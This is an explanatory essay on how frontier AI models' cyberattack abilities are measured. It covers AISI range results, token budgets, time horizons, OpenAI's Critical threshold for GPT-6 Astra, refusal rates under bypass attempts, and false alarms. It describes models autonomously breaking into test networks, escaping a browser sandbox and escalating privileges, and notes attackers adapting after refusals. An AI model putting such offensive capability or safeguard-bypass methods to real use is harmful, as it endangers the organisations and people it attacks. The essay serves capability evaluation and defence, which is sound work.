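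According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, yet Mythos Preview completed it half as often as it completed the 32-step range. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a chain is.

Ten runs can show that a model is able to finish a range, but they are too few to measure how often it does. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%. Two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5's count also differs between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 completions of The Last Ones in 10 runs, while AISI's May update gives 3.

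All these runs also attacked the same network, The Last Ones. More runs would show more precisely how often a model defeats it, but not what share of similar networks the model could defeat.

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the leading models on The Last Ones. A danger threshold depends on whether a model can ever finish, so a lower ranking does not by itself put a model below the threshold.

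### How the compute budget changes the result

A capable model can look harmless when tested under a low token limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million (about five percentage points per doubling), which could be enough to cross a danger threshold.

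An attacker with 50 million tokens could instead make 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the 5% average comes from a few tasks that the model always solves, the short attempts would still succeed on only 5% of tasks. The best way to use a token budget therefore depends on how correlated repeated attempts are.

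*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared long runs with several shorter ones. It used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, and gave most models far more tokens than published tests normally allow. Splitting the token budget across shorter runs helped most on separate questions and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a software project. The comparison did not include the cyber tests, but a long cyberattack also takes place in a persistent environment, where each new attempt has to repeat the early steps.

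Newer models gained more from large compute budgets, so a fixed limit can increasingly understate their abilities. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a function of compute instead of at a single limit. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, and those at low budgets what almost anyone could do.

The researchers also varied whether they told models if an answer was correct. In the cyber tests they always did, but they gave no hints about partial progress. This setup is reasonable for measuring danger, because an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. But it can overstate dependability, because a user who asks for a hotel booking may discover a mistake only on arrival.

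#### Cost per success

Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's average run cost about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, so each success would cost about $33 at a 30% success rate and about $1,000 at a 1% rate. Either amount could be small for an attacker with a valuable target.

As the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls, then rises once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker could spend money most efficiently at the budget where this cost is lowest, but an evaluator who stops there could miss tasks that are solvable only at higher budgets.

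### The ceiling on cyber time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons from a separate set of narrower cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. It uses the 80% horizon for these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes of expert time, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

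The newest of these models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every run. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every run, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

Perfect results on six tasks leave much uncertainty about how a model would do on other long tasks. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Rerunning the same six tasks would not reduce this uncertainty. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

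An 80% horizon is also a cautious measure of an agent's dependability, but not of its danger. If success fell along METR's curve with a slope of 1, an agent's 10% horizon would be 36 times its 80% horizon. For an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, that is nearly ten hours. An attacker who can retry easily may care more about the longer horizon. Moss's distinction between typical and randomly chosen tasks makes any 80% horizon more uncertain.

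### Zero Energy

By December 2026, models could also defeat a much better protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
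|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

These results easily meet a danger threshold for this network. They are weaker evidence of dependability, since an agent with a 78% success rate has a 5% chance of passing 12 runs in a row. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs. That is harmless if a technical fault stopped them, but it inflates the success rate if runs that were going badly were more likely to stop.

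The 12 successes may share a cause. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The fault was part of the network, so an agent could exploit it in any run. Correcting it might lower the chance of success in every run.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. These differences limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies, though Zorz notes that better software, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' performance.

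#### Retrying against defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection software but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. This matters because a danger threshold assumes that attackers can afford to fail. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure alerts defenders, who shut the attacker out for good, with probability d. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

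p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.11 and no defenders, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed. If half of all failures lead to a lockout, the chance of eventually succeeding falls to about 20%. Against strong defenders, the danger therefore depends much more on whether the agent succeeds on the first attempt.

Earlier attempts can also help later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress another model had made on the same target. If a failed attempt leaves an opening, a calculation that assumes attempts are independent underestimates the chance of eventual success. RAND recommends tests with active defenders, which would measure both effects.

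### OpenAI's threshold for Astra

AI developers publish frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working code to exploit them, without human intervention.
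- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

The condition on complete attacks describes a chained task. Neither condition specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a compute budget. A model that completes such an attack once in 100 runs could meet the literal wording, and evaluators could disagree about whether a model that needs a very large compute budget meets it.

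*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also recommends examining the complete chain of an attack. The goal is to find gaps in existing tests and show where defences would help most. A defence that reliably blocks one unavoidable step stops the whole attack, even if the agent performs every other step perfectly.

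#### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI applied such a threshold to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI based this conclusion on benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

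In the expert-led assessments, Astra carried out chains of exploits. It broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Such an attack fails if any step fails, so a working chain is direct evidence that the model can combine the steps, which multiplying its scores on separate tests could not have established.

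OpenAI did not report how many attempts these chains took. That number matters little for judging whether Astra can build one, but it matters more for applying the framework's terms "many" and "all severity levels". One browser, one operating system and a set of flaws in V8 are few independent targets, however often the model succeeded on each. The evidence therefore supports the judgement that Astra has a serious capability better than it supports any claim about how widely that capability applies.

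The Zero Energy results are more directly relevant to the condition about complete attacks, because the models received only the objective and had to develop their own methods. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results came three months after OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra, so they support that decision but did not inform it.

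#### Safeguards need dependability

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its safeguards have to hold almost every time. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If ten such attempts were independent, Astra would refuse all ten with probability 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41%. If instead each request always got the same result, repeating one would not help the attacker, and the chance of ten refusals would stay at 91.5%.

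Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, so neither calculation is safe to rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter test with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is pass^n applied to a safeguard. The tests cover the model alone, and in public use an attacker would also have to get past separate monitoring systems.

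### Cautious proxies

Evaluators often cannot do enough full-length runs to rule out a rare success, so they may use simpler tests that are likely to overstate the danger. One such test measures only the weakest necessary step, because a chain cannot succeed more often than that step. For the agent that passes each of its ten steps 80% of the time, a cautious evaluator would assume a completion rate of 80%, in case the steps all pass or fail together, instead of the 11% expected if they were independent.

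This limit depends on conditions that are hard to check. The step must be necessary, but agents often find other routes to a goal, which is also why milestone estimates can be too low. The separate test must also be no harder than the same step during an attack, when the agent may already have learned something useful about the network.

Evaluators can also count a task as solved if any of many runs succeeds, or act before the measured capability reaches the danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a theoretical argument for acting early. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests may miss a capability but never indicate one the system lacks. The highest level the tests detect is then a lower bound on the true level, so estimates are too low on average.

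If tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, the probability that they detect the crossing of a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−r(y − y*))

where y is the system's true level, at or above y*. At the moment of crossing, the probability is zero. With r = 2, it reaches 63% when the system is half a unit past the threshold and 95% at one and a half units. A developer who instead sets an alarm one and a half units below the threshold has a 95% chance of a warning by the time the system becomes dangerous.

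### False alarms

The same margin can trigger an alarm for a system that is still well below the threshold. Single-step tests cause false alarms too. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk, but the failures that these tests miss would make them overestimate what a model can do in a full attack.

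GPT-5.4 may be an example of a model that passes many separate tasks but fails to complete a chain of dependent ones. Digital Watch reports that it passed 52.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks but finished none of its ten runs of the range The Last Ones. An alarm based on the separate tasks would have been premature for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. It would still have been a useful warning about the field, because Mythos Preview completed the range in April.

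Best-of-many scoring has a different weakness, its sensitivity to grader errors. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs, an agent that can never complete the task has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 runs. People should therefore check each apparent success before acting on it. This is practical when successes are rare, because there are few to check.

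When dangerous models are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly good. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cautious test flags all 5 along with 20% of the others. It then flags 24 models, 19 of them harmless. Acting on every alarm may still be right. If precautions prevent the harm, and unnecessary ones are a twentieth as bad as a missed danger, then precautions are worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. Among the flagged models, that probability is 5/24, or about 21%.

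Precautions can slow a developer down. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Some critics think the alarm about cyber capabilities is exaggerated. According to the research group Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about what the model can do, because safeguards, defenders and a lack of motivated attackers can all prevent harm from a capable model.

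Developers can limit the harm from false alarms by responding in stages. If a cheap, cautious test raises an alarm, they can impose temporary restrictions and do full-length runs on several different targets, with large budgets and active defenders. OpenAI partly followed this approach in the case it announced in August, when it tightened its controls first and confirmed the Critical rating after three and a half weeks of further testing. One confirmed alarm does not show how often such alarms would be false. To estimate that, developers would also have to publish the cases in which they could not rule out a capability and later found that the model lacked it.
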